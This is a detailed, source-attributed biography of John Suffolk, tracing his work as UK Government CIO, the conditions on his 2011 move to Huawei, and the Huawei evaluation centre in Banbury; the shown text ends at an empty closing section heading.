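# John Suffolk: From UK Government Chief Information Officer to Huawei's Global Cyber Security Officer

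## Who is John Suffolk, and how did he reach the top of government IT?

John Suffolk is a British technology executive who served as the UK Government's Chief Information Officer from June 2006 until late 2010. In October 2011 he joined the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei as its global cyber security officer. Before becoming Chief Information Officer, he ran Criminal Justice IT, a unit of the Home Office (the British interior ministry) that linked the computer systems of the police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. He had earlier worked in engineering and financial services.

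Suffolk's career drew notice outside the IT trade press mainly because he moved to Huawei. The company sells phones and makes the equipment that telephone and internet operators use to build their networks, such as mobile base stations and routers. IBTimes' *Huawei hires ex-UK info chief as global cyber security* put its annual revenue at $28 billion in 2011 and ranked it second in the world for network equipment, behind Sweden's Ericsson. A supplier of such equipment could in principle help someone intercept or disrupt the traffic passing through it, and some governments did not trust a Chinese company in that position. When Huawei announced the hire, Capacity Media, a telecoms trade publication, noted accusations that the company had ties with the Chinese military. Commentators suggested that Huawei hired Suffolk to appeal to Western markets that had shut it out.

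Distrust of Huawei had deepened by 2019. The United States was pressing its allies to drop the company, and American and European officials were citing China's laws as evidence that even private firms could act for the state, according to ChinaFile's *What Do the Huawei Indictments Mean for the Future of Global Tech?* (2019). By then Suffolk, who had once shared responsibility for protecting the British government's information, was Huawei's public voice on security.

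A chief information officer (CIO) is the executive in charge of an organisation's information technology. A chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting those systems and the data in them. British public bodies also have a Senior Information Risk Owner (SIRO), who answers for risks to the organisation's information. Government used the term SIRO for the security side of Suffolk's job, while his later biographies, such as the World Economic Forum's *John Suffolk*, call him "CIO and CISO". The Government CIO worked in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the work of the other ministries. The post was created in 2004, and Suffolk was its second holder.

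Most of the dates in Suffolk's career come from sources published at the time. Stevenson's *Britannia director ousted after board clash over strategy* (2003) covers the end of his years at Britannia Building Society. The Cabinet Office's announcement of his promotion, *John Suffolk appointed as Chief Information Officer* (2006), dates both of his government appointments, though The Independent's *Whitehall top job goes to Clarke's tech expert* gives a date for one of them that differs by a month. The date of his departure comes from ITPro's *Government CIO to step down*. iTnews' *Huawei hires British government IT czar* gives the same Huawei starting date as IBTimes and adds that the Prime Minister, David Cameron, had cleared the move. Computer Weekly's *Huawei cyber security chief John Suffolk* shows that his title had grown to include privacy by 2019. Only his job at the mortgage lender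 Birmingham Midshires, which appears in a conference biography, Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*, has no date.

| Dates | Post | Organisation | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 (inferred from the next post) | Director of customer services | Birmingham Midshires | Singapore International Cyber Week names the post but gives no dates |
| 1998 to 2 April 2003 | Operations director at departure; on the board from 2001 | Britannia Building Society | Stevenson |
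| February 2004 to June 2006 | Director General, Criminal Justice IT | Home Office | Cabinet Office; The Independent says January 2004 |
| June 2006 to late 2010 | Government Chief Information Officer | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office for the start; ITPro for the end |
| From 1 October 2011 | Global Cyber Security Officer | Huawei | IBTimes; iTnews |
| By 2019 | Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer | Huawei | Computer Weekly |

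These dates put Suffolk in government for a little under seven years, including about four and a half as CIO. His biographies round both figures up. The Singapore biography gives "more than seven years" in government, and Global Initiative's *John Suffolk*, a profile on the site of a network he belonged to, gives five years as CIO and CISO.

### Building societies

Suffolk joined the civil service late, after more than 25 years in IT and large change programmes. Dataquest's *IT has lowered the cost of delivering citizen services*, an interview he gave as Government CIO, includes a short summary of that career. It lists two spells as a CIO and posts as customer services director, operations director and managing director, but names no employers. The customer services post matches one at Birmingham Midshires in the Singapore biography, which also lists an MBA from the University of Wolverhampton,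 without a year. Speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, so the lender's name and the degree are less well supported than the dates in the table from 1998 on.

Suffolk's time at Britannia is much better documented. Britannia was the country's second largest building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers, with 2.8 million members and 170 branches. Suffolk arrived in 1998, joined the board in 2001 and ran the mortgage and savings business. In January 2002 the society appointed a new chief executive, Neville Richardson, who began to reorganise it. Suffolk disagreed with the direction. The board met on 1 April 2003 and quickly decided that his position was untenable, and he left the next day "at the request of the board". A Britannia spokesman told Stevenson that the chief executive had wanted a unanimous view on strategy. The article includes no comment from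 Suffolk and does not specify which part of the strategy he opposed.

Sources disagree about his title at Britannia. Techtaxi's *Joined-up Justice director general John Suffolk takes the eGovernment Unit job* (2006), a blog's copy of a trade press report, describes him as IT director, while later biographies give operations director and managing director. Stevenson's report settles the main point, because it dates from the week he left and calls him operations director. The managing director title also predates his Huawei biographies. Rothwell used it alongside operations director when reporting his Home Office appointment for the *Law Gazette*, a magazine for solicitors. Richardson was chief executive when Suffolk left, so the title cannot mean that Suffolk was in overall charge then, and it most likely refers to the mortgage and savings business. "IT director" may describe an earlier job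 at the society, which would fit his two spells as CIO, or it may be shorthand used by journalists who knew him through IT.

### Criminal Justice IT

The biographies list no post between Britannia and the Home Office, a gap of about ten months. The Cabinet Office dates his appointment as Director General of Criminal Justice IT (CJIT) to February 2004, as does Techtaxi's *John Suffolk steps into Ian Watmore's shoes* (2006), another copied press report. Only The Independent gives January, and the official announcement is the better authority. Suffolk took over an existing post. The government had appointed a director general for criminal justice IT on 12 December 2001, according to the minister Hilary Benn's answer to Parliament in Hansard, the official record of debates.

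The unit's task was to pass data through every stage of a criminal case without anyone retyping it. When police arrest someone, they create a custody record and a case file. The file goes to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings prosecutions in England and Wales, then to the courts, and the result goes back to the Police National Computer. In 2004 these steps were barely connected. Lynham (2004), in *VSJ*, reported on a parliamentary IT meeting that June at which Suffolk spoke alongside the Chief Constable of Warwickshire and a deputy head of Europol. The CPS was handling over a million cases a year and typing in the information, while most court data was on paper.

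Much of the difficulty came from divided control of the money. England and Wales had 43 police forces, each with its own priorities and accountable for its own spending. Warwickshire bought its first command and control system in 1999, 25 years after the neighbouring West Midlands force bought one. Large suppliers saw little reason to develop a product that most forces might never adopt. The prosecutors, courts, prisons, probation service and youth offending teams added more decision makers. Computing's *We are ambitious, but we need to be realistic* counted seven independent bodies in the criminal justice system and ranked the project with the National Health Service's IT programme as the most challenging in the public sector.

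The government responded by leaving each agency with its own system and building a link between them. Yvette Cooper, then a minister in the Lord Chancellor's Department, told Parliament in March 2003 that a Criminal Justice Exchange would connect existing and new systems in stages, so that courts and other agencies could share case data electronically, including bail information. Hansard (2003) records £834 million of new money over three years for the wider programme of IT and business change.

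By 2006 the usual figure for the programme was £2 billion. LCCSA's *Liverpool centre pilots shared justice systems* (2006), a press item on the site of an association of London criminal solicitors, breaks this down into £1.2 billion already committed and £800 million that the Home Office announced in 2004. Rothwell's report of Suffolk's appointment gives only the £1.2 billion, so the two totals belong to different dates. CJIT managed this spending, but Suffolk was not responsible for every system it funded. On 24 April 2006 the Home Office (2006) listed the "senior responsible owner", the official accountable for delivery, of each of ten programmes. Suffolk was listed for the CJIT programme and its exchange. Other officials were listed for the police custody and case preparation systems, the offender assessment system and the National Offender Management Service, and Suffolk's exchange could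 carry only what those systems produced.

The results up to 2006 were partial. An early link between police custody files and prosecution files went live in Rugby, Warwickshire, at about the time Suffolk was appointed. By 2005 police and prosecutors had begun using a first release of the exchange, and the CPS, magistrates' courts, prisons and probation service had a joined-up IT infrastructure. But CJIT missed its central goal, planned in 2002 before Suffolk joined, of giving the core agencies electronic access to shared case files by March 2006. By April 2006 it had dropped that ministerial target, according to the LCCSA item. Staff from several agencies did track cases on a shared system at a community justice centre in Liverpool, which CJIT helped to fund, but this was a pilot at one site.

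Assessments after he left were harsher. White wrote in the *Law Gazette* that the justice system's secure email had failed among solicitors and barristers, and that systems for sharing information across the agencies had stalled. He was responding to the chief executive of the Courts Service, who had just told a conference that secure email was a success. At the same conference, Matt Howell of the consultancy Capgemini asked whether a police officer could look up information and know that it was complete across the whole system, and answered "probably no". White criticised Libra, the magistrates' courts system, most sharply, but it was not among the programmes listed under Suffolk's name.

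A decade after Suffolk left, a joint report by the chief inspector of the CPS and an inspector of constabulary reached a similar view. It found that plans to join up the agencies' digital systems were still some way off, Civil Service World reported. Many managers and ministers had followed Suffolk by then, so the delay is weak evidence about his two years, but it does suggest that the obstacles described at the 2004 meeting were real. The basic design has also lasted. The technology trade association techUK has published a description of today's Criminal Justice Secure Exchange as a "digital post office" between agencies that still typically run separate case systems.

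### The appointment of April 2006

Jim Murphy, the Cabinet Office minister, announced on 26 April 2006 that Suffolk would be the next Government CIO. He replaced Ian Watmore, who had moved to head the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, a team that tracked progress on the government's main promises. Suffolk was to start in early June and report to Watmore. Tony Blair, then Prime Minister, approved the appointment. Suffolk had been in post for a year when Gordon Brown took office in June 2007, and he served most of his term under Brown's government.

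According to the Cabinet Office announcement, Suffolk would lead the IT profession across the wider public sector, use technology to help change public services, push departments towards shared services and act as the "face" of government IT at home and abroad. He would also chair the CIO Council, a group of IT leaders from across the public sector that he had belonged to since it began. Much of this work served Transformational Government, a November 2005 strategy for redesigning services around citizens and businesses. The announcement did not list information security among his duties, although it later became the part of his government record most relevant to Huawei.

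Watmore argued that Suffolk suited the role because he had both a career in financial services and experience leading Criminal Justice IT. Neither Watmore nor Murphy cited results from the justice programme in the announcement.

Suffolk came from the Home Office at an awkward time. In spring 2006 it emerged that Britain had released more than 1,000 foreign prisoners without considering them for deportation, and Charles Clarke lost his job as Home Secretary over it in May. Insiders told The Independent that a new computer system at the immigration directorate had contributed, because officials could not retrieve data about released prisoners. The directorate was one of the bodies that Suffolk's programme was meant to link. A Home Office spokesman denied that Suffolk had any role in the immigration systems, and the department said the criminal justice system was not yet connected to them and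 so could not have caused the failure.

The same newspaper described his new job as taking responsibility for all of Whitehall's computer systems. The official announcement described a narrower role, leading a profession and chairing a council, and did not mention control over departments' budgets or systems.

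## What did he do as Government CIO, and how much power did he have?

Suffolk was in charge of the government's IT strategy, but he could not order a department to follow it. Departments held their own budgets and signed their own contracts. He had a say in who became a department's CIO, and from 2008 departments needed his agreement to open a new website. Otherwise he relied on persuasion. He served under three prime ministers and resigned in November 2010.

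The duties that the Cabinet Office announced in 2006 centred on the CIO Council and the Transformational Government strategy. They included promoting shared services, in which several public bodies use one payroll or finance system instead of each running its own. Suffolk reported to his predecessor, Ian Watmore, and so had a less direct line to ministers than was planned when the post was new. In February 2004 a minister said that the first holder would report to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, and to the Minister for the Cabinet Office (Hansard, 2004).

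### Closing websites

Under Gordon Brown the government was moving most of its online information to two sites, Directgov for citizens and Business Link for companies, and closing hundreds of others, but nobody knew how many sites it had. On 28 November 2007 Suffolk told MPs that he could easily identify only addresses ending in .gov.uk, and that public bodies also used others, according to *Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence* (2007). The committee's chairman asked why government had allowed ten years of uncoordinated growth. Suffolk replied that he did not think it was "a government issue", because organisations everywhere had created websites for one purpose at a time.

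He also told the Public Accounts Committee that recent research placed the UK in the top five in Europe. The chairman pointed to a chart showing the country behind 11 others in the share of people who had looked for government information online. Suffolk answered with a different measure, how many people used the internet daily. When another MP, Davidson, feared that his poorer constituents would lose out, Suffolk assured him that the strategy "absolutely is not to put everything on the internet" and that other channels would remain. His colleague Alexis Cleveland conceded to the committee that she could not trace any savings from online services into those channels.

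The hearing led to Suffolk's one clear veto. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Sixteenth Report* recommended that no new government website be opened without the CIO's agreement. The Cabinet Office accepted this in July 2008 and added that a committee of ministers must also agree, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the First and Second Special Reports* (2008). The Central Office of Information, the government's communications agency, led the reviews that closed old sites.

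Press coverage later gave Suffolk more credit than the evidence supports. IT World Canada, reporting on his resignation email, wrote that he closed some 550 websites in 2007. But in November 2007, officials had told the committee that 551 sites were due to close and only 90 had closed. Most of the closures came later, and the government shed more than 1,000 websites between 2008 and early 2011, according to *Information and Communications Technology in government*, a 2011 review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

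### Leading the IT profession

Suffolk was also Head of Profession for IT, responsible for the skills and standing of IT staff across government. In 2010, according to Keeling's *Interview John Suffolk*, Suffolk's team scored staff against the Skills Framework for the Information Age, a standard list of IT skills, so that departments could see which skills they lacked. The team also matched people finishing one project with vacancies elsewhere. Suffolk took part in appointing each department's CIO, and he said only two of those appointed in the previous two years had since left the civil service.

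He kept the central team small, arguing that a larger one would end up doing the departments' work for them. He relied instead on "leads" around the public sector who recruited others. About 200 people worked on professional skills this way, and 86 on making IT greener.

The Cabinet Office began a graduate scheme for technology staff in 2007-08. By early 2011 the scheme had placed 47 people in ten departments and had lost none of them. The wider effort to improve skills moved slowly, partly because there was no clear mandate to apply the skills framework, according to the National Audit Office. Only four departmental CIOs sat on their department's board in 2010, and many were not regularly involved in approving investments. Helping to choose the CIOs therefore gave Suffolk limited influence over what departments bought.

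### The strategy of January 2010

Suffolk's most ambitious plan appeared on 27 January 2010, in the last months of Brown's government. The Cabinet Office's *Radical shift in Government ICT will save £3.2 billion annually* (2010) announced a strategy with 14 strands, from shared networks to project delivery. Its main idea was that public bodies should stop paying separately for the same technology and instead rent computing power and software as needed from a shared service called the "G-Cloud". Keeling (2010) reported that Suffolk launched the strategy in an online video that mentioned the G-Cloud alongside Google and Microsoft.

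| Measure | Intended change | Promised saving |
|---|---|---|
| Public Sector Network | One network in place of many separate ones | £500 million a year by 2014 |
| Data centres | Hundreds reduced to between 10 and 12 | £300 million |
| Government Applications Store | Public bodies share and reuse software | About £500 million a year |
| Common desktop | One set of designs for office computers | £400 million a year |

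These four measures total about £1.7 billion, so nearly half of the promised £3.2 billion had to come from elsewhere in the strategy. The network figure, which Keeling (2010) reported that April, assumed that 80 per cent of the public sector would join. The Society of IT Managers wanted the government to offer incentives. Suffolk refused, saying that a saving of 15 to 35 per cent "is incentive enough".

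The number of existing data centres was also uncertain. Suffolk told Dataquest that 12 data centres would replace 500, while Keeling's April article put the existing number at 130. The National Audit Office cited a Cabinet Office count of 220, with only 7 per cent of their capacity in use on average. The counts may cover different parts of the public sector. Suffolk also said each new centre would cost 250 million to build, presumably in pounds. All twelve would therefore cost 3 billion, about a year of the promised savings.

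The strategy also depended on suppliers. Suffolk wanted them to license software to the Crown as a whole, so that one public body could reuse what another had bought. Some agreed, but he summed up the response of others as "Absolutely over my dead body". He hoped the applications store would let firms offer software without building the infrastructure beneath it. The Register listed a greater role for small suppliers among his campaigns, but progress on that was limited. In early 2011, 18 suppliers still did 80 per cent of central government's IT work.

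Information security was another of the 14 strands. Computer Weekly's *Will John Suffolk be the last government CIO?* described him as the "senior responsible owner" for information assurance, which means managing the risks to data and the systems that hold it. Silicon UK's *British Government's IT Chief To Quit* called him both CIO and information security officer. Both descriptions support the title "CISO" in his later biographies. But he was not in sole charge of security, which the National Audit Office listed among the specialist areas that belonged to departments with the relevant expertise.

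### The coalition's spending controls

In opposition, the Conservatives had promised to let the Government CIO approve all major IT contracts, according to Computer Weekly. When David Cameron's coalition took office in May 2010, it tightened central control but gave the new powers to others. Departments now needed Francis Maude, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, to approve any IT contract worth more than £1 million. Maude and a new Cabinet Office unit, the Efficiency and Reform Group, led talks to cut the cost of existing contracts. Watmore had returned to the Cabinet Office as the group's chief operating officer.

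The Register reported that Suffolk was heavily involved in those talks. The first round, in July 2010, covered 19 suppliers. The National Audit Office put the potential savings at up to £800 million if departments and suppliers carried out the agreements in full, but warned that nobody had audited the figure. The Cabinet Office's *Government appoints Chief Procurement Officer to cut waste* later presented £800 million as money already saved. Suffolk can claim some credit for the savings, whatever their true size, but Maude and the Efficiency and Reform Group led the work.

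Maude's veto gave him leverage that Suffolk had never had. Departments submitted 76 projects worth at least £1.7 billion, and Maude turned down only six, but the threat of refusal also led them to cancel many others without submitting them.

### £16 billion and 50,000 staff

The profile on Global Initiative's site describes Suffolk as "steering £16bn IT budget per annum using 50,000 IT professionals". The sum itself is sound. *The £16 billion question* (Institute for Government, 2011) explains that it is a Treasury estimate of IT spending across the whole of government. The staff figure is plausible, as estimates ranged from 35,000 to well over 135,000 depending on whether they included contractors, and the profile specifies that its number is "after outsourcing".

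But Suffolk did not allocate that money or employ those people. Computer Weekly described his role for much of his tenure as governance and advice, with no power to overrule departmental CIOs, enforce policies or make final budget decisions. Suffolk likewise told Dataquest that contracts were the prerogative of departments and their suppliers. These limits are compatible with "steering" a budget if that means setting a common direction for spending that other people controlled.

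Suffolk defended this arrangement by arguing that officials who had helped to design a shared system would be less likely to reject it, and that departments had failed to share in the past because they did not know what others owned. But he expected departments to keep to what the CIO Council had agreed. "We will actually go into a department and intervene," he told Keeling. In practice, if a public body planned a new data centre against the strategy, Suffolk would have a chat with whoever was making the decision, Keeling reported.

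Others doubted that this was enough. The think tank Institute for Government (2009) concluded that the CIO Council had little capacity or authority to enforce its decisions. Michael Hallsworth, who worked on the study, told Phillips of Public Finance magazine that departments were free to ignore advice even when it could save money. He wanted a minister for IT and a board that could settle conflicts between departments, since CIOs lacked the standing to do so. Graeme Swan of the accountancy firm Ernst & Young blamed incentives. He said that departments insisted their processes were unique when only about 5 per cent were, and that CIOs built careers on large projects and growing budgets.

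The National Audit Office's review, published three months after Suffolk resigned, mostly supports the critics. It attributed slow progress on cross-government plans to relying on persuasion and personal networks, and to a financial accountability system that led departments to put their own priorities first. The 2010 strategy had been running for only about a year by then, but the review covered the whole decade.

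Suffolk's biographies also cite two rankings. Global Initiative's profile says that "CBS/Silicon" voted him the most influential CIO in 2010. The technology site silicon.com did run such a contest, the CIO50. Its first winner, Paul Coby of British Airways, was named most influential CIO, according to Breaking Travel News' *BA's Coby is top UK CIO* (2007). In 2010, nearly three dozen prominent IT chiefs voted alongside a silicon.com jury and an expert panel, according to Cambridge Assessment (2010), an exam board whose own CIO made that year's list. Neither account mentions Suffolk, so his first place rests on his biographies. So does the claim that he ranked in the top five people in technology "behind Sir Tim Berners-Lee", the inventor of the World Wide Web. This second ranking is the weaker of the two because the profile gives no publisher or year for it.

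### Resignation

Suffolk confirmed on 15 November 2010 that he would leave by the end of the year. He told Collins, in *John Suffolk, Government CIO, to leave*, that "just under five years is a good stint" and that the new government should have a clear run with new policies and people. In his resignation email he wrote that he had achieved what he set out to do and that it was time to "get out of the way". ITPro asked the Cabinet Office for his exact reasons but received only a tribute from the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Gus O'Donnell.

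Tola Sargeant of the research firm TechMarketView told Silicon UK that her firm had long suspected Suffolk would not want another four years in the job and might leave once the coalition had settled in. That fits his own explanation. The coalition had given its new powers over IT spending to Maude rather than to the CIO, which could have made the post less attractive, but Suffolk praised Maude warmly and said they shared an agenda.

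Suffolk also claimed in the email that when he joined government, it had no strategies for open source software, which anyone may use and modify. But the Cabinet Office had issued a policy on it in 2002, two years before he arrived at the Home Office. He added that 14 other countries at a recent conference were all following Britain's approach to data centres and cloud computing, though the only evidence for this is his own statement.

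The Register gave his salary as £207,000, which falls within the £205,000 to £209,999 band on the Cabinet Office's official pay list for 2010. The list puts three of his Cabinet Office colleagues above him, although ITPro called him the second highest paid civil servant. He coordinated government IT but earned less than Joe Harley, one of the departmental CIOs he was trying to persuade. Harley, the CIO of the Department for Work and Pensions, earned £262,500.

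Reports differ on when he left. iTnews' *UK appoints Government-wide CIO* gives November 2010, while The Register gives the end of the year. Computer Weekly understood that he would stay on the public payroll until the end of March 2011.

### What became of the post

Watmore stood in and chaired the CIO Council while officials debated whether to replace Suffolk. Early in 2011 the government chose Harley, who kept his job at the Department for Work and Pensions. Until then the post had been full-time and based in the Cabinet Office. Harley took over the work on cloud computing and consolidation, and ITPro's *Joe Harley welcomed as Government CIO* reported that he would also help appoint departmental CIOs, as Suffolk had done.

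The coalition kept much of Suffolk's programme but relied less on persuasion. Its strategy continued to consolidate data centres and move to cloud computing, and it would "mandate the reuse" of proven common applications, according to The Commonwealth's *Government ICT Strategy*. The Institute for Government welcomed the strategy but objected to the lack of an independent CIO. When Andy Nelson succeeded Harley, the Cabinet Office's *New government Chief Information Officer announced* (2012) confirmed that Nelson would remain CIO of the Ministry of Justice. The Institute repeated its concern, fearing that he would not have enough power to influence the civil service's leaders.

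On 14 March 2013 the government abolished the roles of Government CIO and Head of Profession and gave their duties to the Government Digital Service (GDS), a Cabinet Office team that built online services. Its director, Mike Bracken, explained why in the GDS post *Of the web, not on the web* (2013). He wrote that so much government data sat in outsourced systems that many departmental CIOs had become contract managers, and he wanted digital leaders and chief operating officers to take charge instead. In a comment beneath the post, Steve Hodgkinson of the analyst firm Ovum warned that unless government worked out why CIOs had struggled, their successors could be in the same position within three to five years.

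## How did he move to Huawei, and on what conditions?

Suffolk needed the Prime Minister's permission to join Huawei. David Cameron gave it in July 2011 but required him to wait until six months after leaving the civil service. For two years Suffolk also could not advise Huawei on British government contracts, lobby the government or recruit its staff. He started work on 1 October 2011.

Suffolk stepped down as CIO at the end of 2010 but remained a civil servant until March 2011. In February 2011, he asked the government to clear a job offer from Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, according to iTnews.

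### How the vetting worked

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised the Prime Minister on jobs that the most senior officials wanted to take within two years of leaving Crown service (employment by the state). The rules were mainly meant to prevent a new job from looking like a reward for favours, and to stop the employer from profiting from what the official knew about its competitors or unannounced policy.

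Suffolk's case appears in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA)'s *Thirteenth Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012), which also explains the procedure. Applicants filled in a form, giving details of any official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years. A colleague, usually a manager, countersigned it, and the department added its own view. ACOBA could then consult the security services and meet the applicant before it wrote to the Prime Minister, who made the decision.

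ACOBA aimed to give its advice within 20 working days of receiving a complete form, and did so in 77 per cent of cases that year. Suffolk's clearance took about five months. His department may have caused some of the delay, but ACOBA also wrote that it had made "a thorough investigation of the case".

ACOBA's powers were weak. It could recommend a wait of up to two years or advise that a job was unsuitable, but it had no legal power to block an appointment and no means of checking that people kept to their conditions. It relied on publicity, releasing its advice once someone had taken up or announced a post. It did not call any appointment unsuitable in 2011-12, though it noted that applicants often withdrew when it signalled that it might. Nearly every case that reached the public was therefore an approval, so the terms attached to Suffolk's job are better evidence of official concerns than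 the approval itself.

### The terms

Another former official, Sir Andrew Cahn, joined Huawei in the same year. He had been chief executive of UK Trade and Investment, the government's trade promotion body, and became part-time chair of Huawei's new UK advisory board in May 2011. ACOBA's report includes both men.

| Subject | Suffolk | Cahn |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged government information | Not to use it, with no end date | No term |
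| Government endorsement of Huawei's products | Not to imply it, with no end date | No term |
| Advice from the security authorities | To seek it before starting | No term |
| Waiting period | Six months | None |
| Advising on bids for UK government contracts | Banned for two years | No term |
| Lobbying the government | Banned for two years | Banned for two years |
| Contacting government employees to recruit them | Banned for two years | No term |

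ACOBA based its recommendation on understandings about information, endorsement and security advice. Cameron imposed the waiting period and the bans on Suffolk as formal conditions.

The term on privileged information restated a duty of confidentiality that Suffolk already owed. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Minutes of the meeting held on Tuesday 24 May 2011* (2011), it had no end date because government lawyers had recently advised the committee that such terms should not be time-limited. The term on endorsement also had no end date and covered his dealings with other companies and organisations, although ITPro's *Ex-Government CIO becomes Huawei security chief* reported that it barred him for two years from endorsing deals between Huawei and the British government. He could promote his experience to Huawei's customers, but he could not suggest that the government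 endorsed the company's products.

Suffolk also had to ask the security authorities about "any risks to the confidentiality of communications" that his new job might create. This wording suggests a concern that others might get hold of his communications, separate from any concern about what he might disclose himself. IBTimes reported that the job was at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, China, although ACOBA named the company's British subsidiary as his employer.

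The six-month wait ran from his last day of paid service in March 2011. Approval came only in July, so the wait delayed him by less than three months after that. The two-year bans ran from the same day in March, so they expired about 18 months after he started at Huawei.

The ban on advising about bids covered every UK department and agency, and applied to any company associated with Huawei as well as the subsidiary. But Huawei's main British customers were private telephone operators such as BT, O2 and TalkTalk, and the ban did not stop him from helping Huawei sell to them.

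Under rules introduced in February 2011, ACOBA's default for everyone was a two-year lobbying ban, so Suffolk's is not a sign of any particular suspicion. The ban on recruiting is more distinctive, and ACOBA gave no reason for it, but Huawei was then hiring for a new security centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and some of the centre's staff came from government.

ACOBA also did not explain why it treated Cahn more lightly. Cahn's post was part-time and advisory, while Suffolk was taking a full-time job in charge of security. Suffolk had also been the government's Senior Information Risk Owner, a title ACOBA included in his entry. The comparison suggests that officials were more worried about what Suffolk knew and what he would be doing at Huawei than about Huawei as an employer.

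### Was it "unprecedented"?

A Cabinet Office spokesman said that an "unprecedented number of conditions" applied to the appointment, according to Computer Weekly's *Former government CIO John Suffolk joins Huawei as head of cybersecurity*. ACOBA's tables do not count conditions, but they do show how common a long wait was.

Suffolk's six-month wait was uncommon but had clear precedents. In 2011-12 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) considered 56 applications from civil servants, and 11 of them led to a waiting period. Seven of these waits lasted three months, Suffolk's lasted six months, and three lasted a year or more. The year before, six of 63 applications led to a six-month wait and two to a wait of a year, according to ACOBA's *Twelfth Annual Report 2010-2011*.

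The spokesman's claim about the number of conditions is more plausible. Suffolk's entry contains seven conditions if the bans on lobbying and recruiting count separately, while most entries in the same report contain one or two. But in October 2011 Christine Gilbert, the former chief inspector of schools, received clearance to work as a consultant with nearly as many, six, including a three-month wait.

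### The centre in Banbury

Suffolk may have had dealings with Huawei before he joined it. GovInsider's *Huawei's Cybersecurity Chief calls for more focus on AI security*, an interview he gave while at the company, credits him with bringing together GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the Cabinet Office and the trade department to discuss how to handle new suppliers. According to the article, this led to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where specialists examine Huawei equipment used in British networks.

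The fullest official account of the centre's origins is the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, traced them to 2003, when BT told officials that Huawei wanted to supply its new national network. Officials from several departments considered blocking the deal but decided that this could damage trade and diplomatic relations and expose the government to a claim for hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation. BT signed the contract in 2005, and officials did not tell ministers about the security concerns until January 2006.

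At first, BT and GCHQ managed the risk together. Then Huawei won business from other operators, and in February 2010 the government proposed a security centre to Huawei's British arm. The centre opened that November. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who were British and had security clearance. Their main task was to check hardware and software updates, because GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden there. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) gave the same explanation for the timing, saying that the centre extended to other operators the kind of protection BT already had.

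These dates fit Suffolk's claim, since he was CIO from the proposal to the opening and information security was among his duties. But only the interview credits him with any part in founding the centre. Neither document does, nor do two later official accounts, the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and the introduction to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report*. The introduction describes the centre as part of a set of arrangements that Huawei reached with the government in 2010.

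GCHQ, the Cabinet Office and the trade department were already dealing with the Huawei question in 2003 and 2004, before Suffolk had any responsibility for government-wide IT. He may have convened later discussions, but he did not begin the cooperation. GovInsider also wrongly describes intelligence agents at the centre vetting the equipment and certifying it as safe. The centre's staff worked for Huawei, and the government did not expect them to find every flaw.

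That arrangement troubled the Intelligence and Security Committee, which had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. It warned that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and found that the centre had only begun to receive some of the code it needed in March 2012. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre later in 2013 and concluded that its staff should stay with Huawei, because outsiders would struggle to get full access to the company's code and engineers. He recommended that GCHQ take the lead in choosing senior staff and chair a new oversight board, which later criticised Huawei's software.

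### A briefing in China

The committee's chronology includes one event that may connect Suffolk to Huawei more directly. In January 2011 GCHQ's security specialists, BT and "the then Government Chief Information Officer" briefed Huawei's headquarters in China on problems in its equipment, which Huawei agreed to fix. The committee did not name the official.

By then Suffolk had given up the post but was still a civil servant. Ian Watmore was standing in, and IFSEC Insider's *Joe Harley CBE appointed CIO for UK Government* (2011) did not report the choice of a successor until 2 February. The description fits Suffolk better than Watmore or Harley, but the date makes this uncertain, and no official account confirms that Suffolk took part.

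If he did, he met his future employer on government business only weeks before he asked for permission to join it. The rules required applicants to declare such dealings but did not forbid them from taking the job. ACOBA's published entry mentions no dealings between Suffolk and Huawei.

### Why Huawei hired him

Huawei announced Suffolk's appointment on 1 August 2011. Its deputy chairman, Ken Hu, told the press that Suffolk would improve the company's ability to handle security problems and support its "reputation among customers". ChannelNews' *Huawei Suffolkates Cyber Threats With Ex-UK Govt Head Of IT Security* reports that the company also linked the hire to its growth beyond telephone operators, its traditional market. Suffolk would develop a security strategy for the whole business, from research to sales, and make employees more aware of security.

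Journalists focused on Huawei's reputation. Caixin's *Huawei Hires Former U.K. Gov't CIO* (2011) noted that Suffolk was the first person to hold the title and described his hiring as an apparent attempt to calm international security concerns. ITPro suggested that putting a former British official in charge of security could ease fears about the company. Information Age considered the appointment significant for Huawei and linked it to the company's plans to expand in the United States.

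The timing supports this reading. Huawei published the names of its board members in March 2011 to counter claims that it was close to the Chinese state. Cahn joined in May, and Suffolk's appointment followed in August. The Intelligence and Security Committee later described a "large-scale PR campaign" by the company and cited a paper on cyber security that Suffolk wrote in 2012 as part of it, but did not say that Huawei had hired him for publicity. Hu's statement gave both security and image as reasons, and a company under suspicion had good cause to want to improve both.

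Suffolk announced the move on his blog, writing that security had been "a core part of my thinking, planning and execution" during his years as "UK Government CIO and CISO". He was therefore already using the title in his later biographies before he started at Huawei. He argued that as people relied more on technology, they needed to "come together globally" against those who would exploit its weaknesses. He described his job as building security into Huawei's products, its dealings with customers and its supply chain. In the passages that ITPro and Computer Weekly quoted, he explains why he wanted to work on security, but not why he chose Huawei.

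## What has he done and said as Huawei's security chief?

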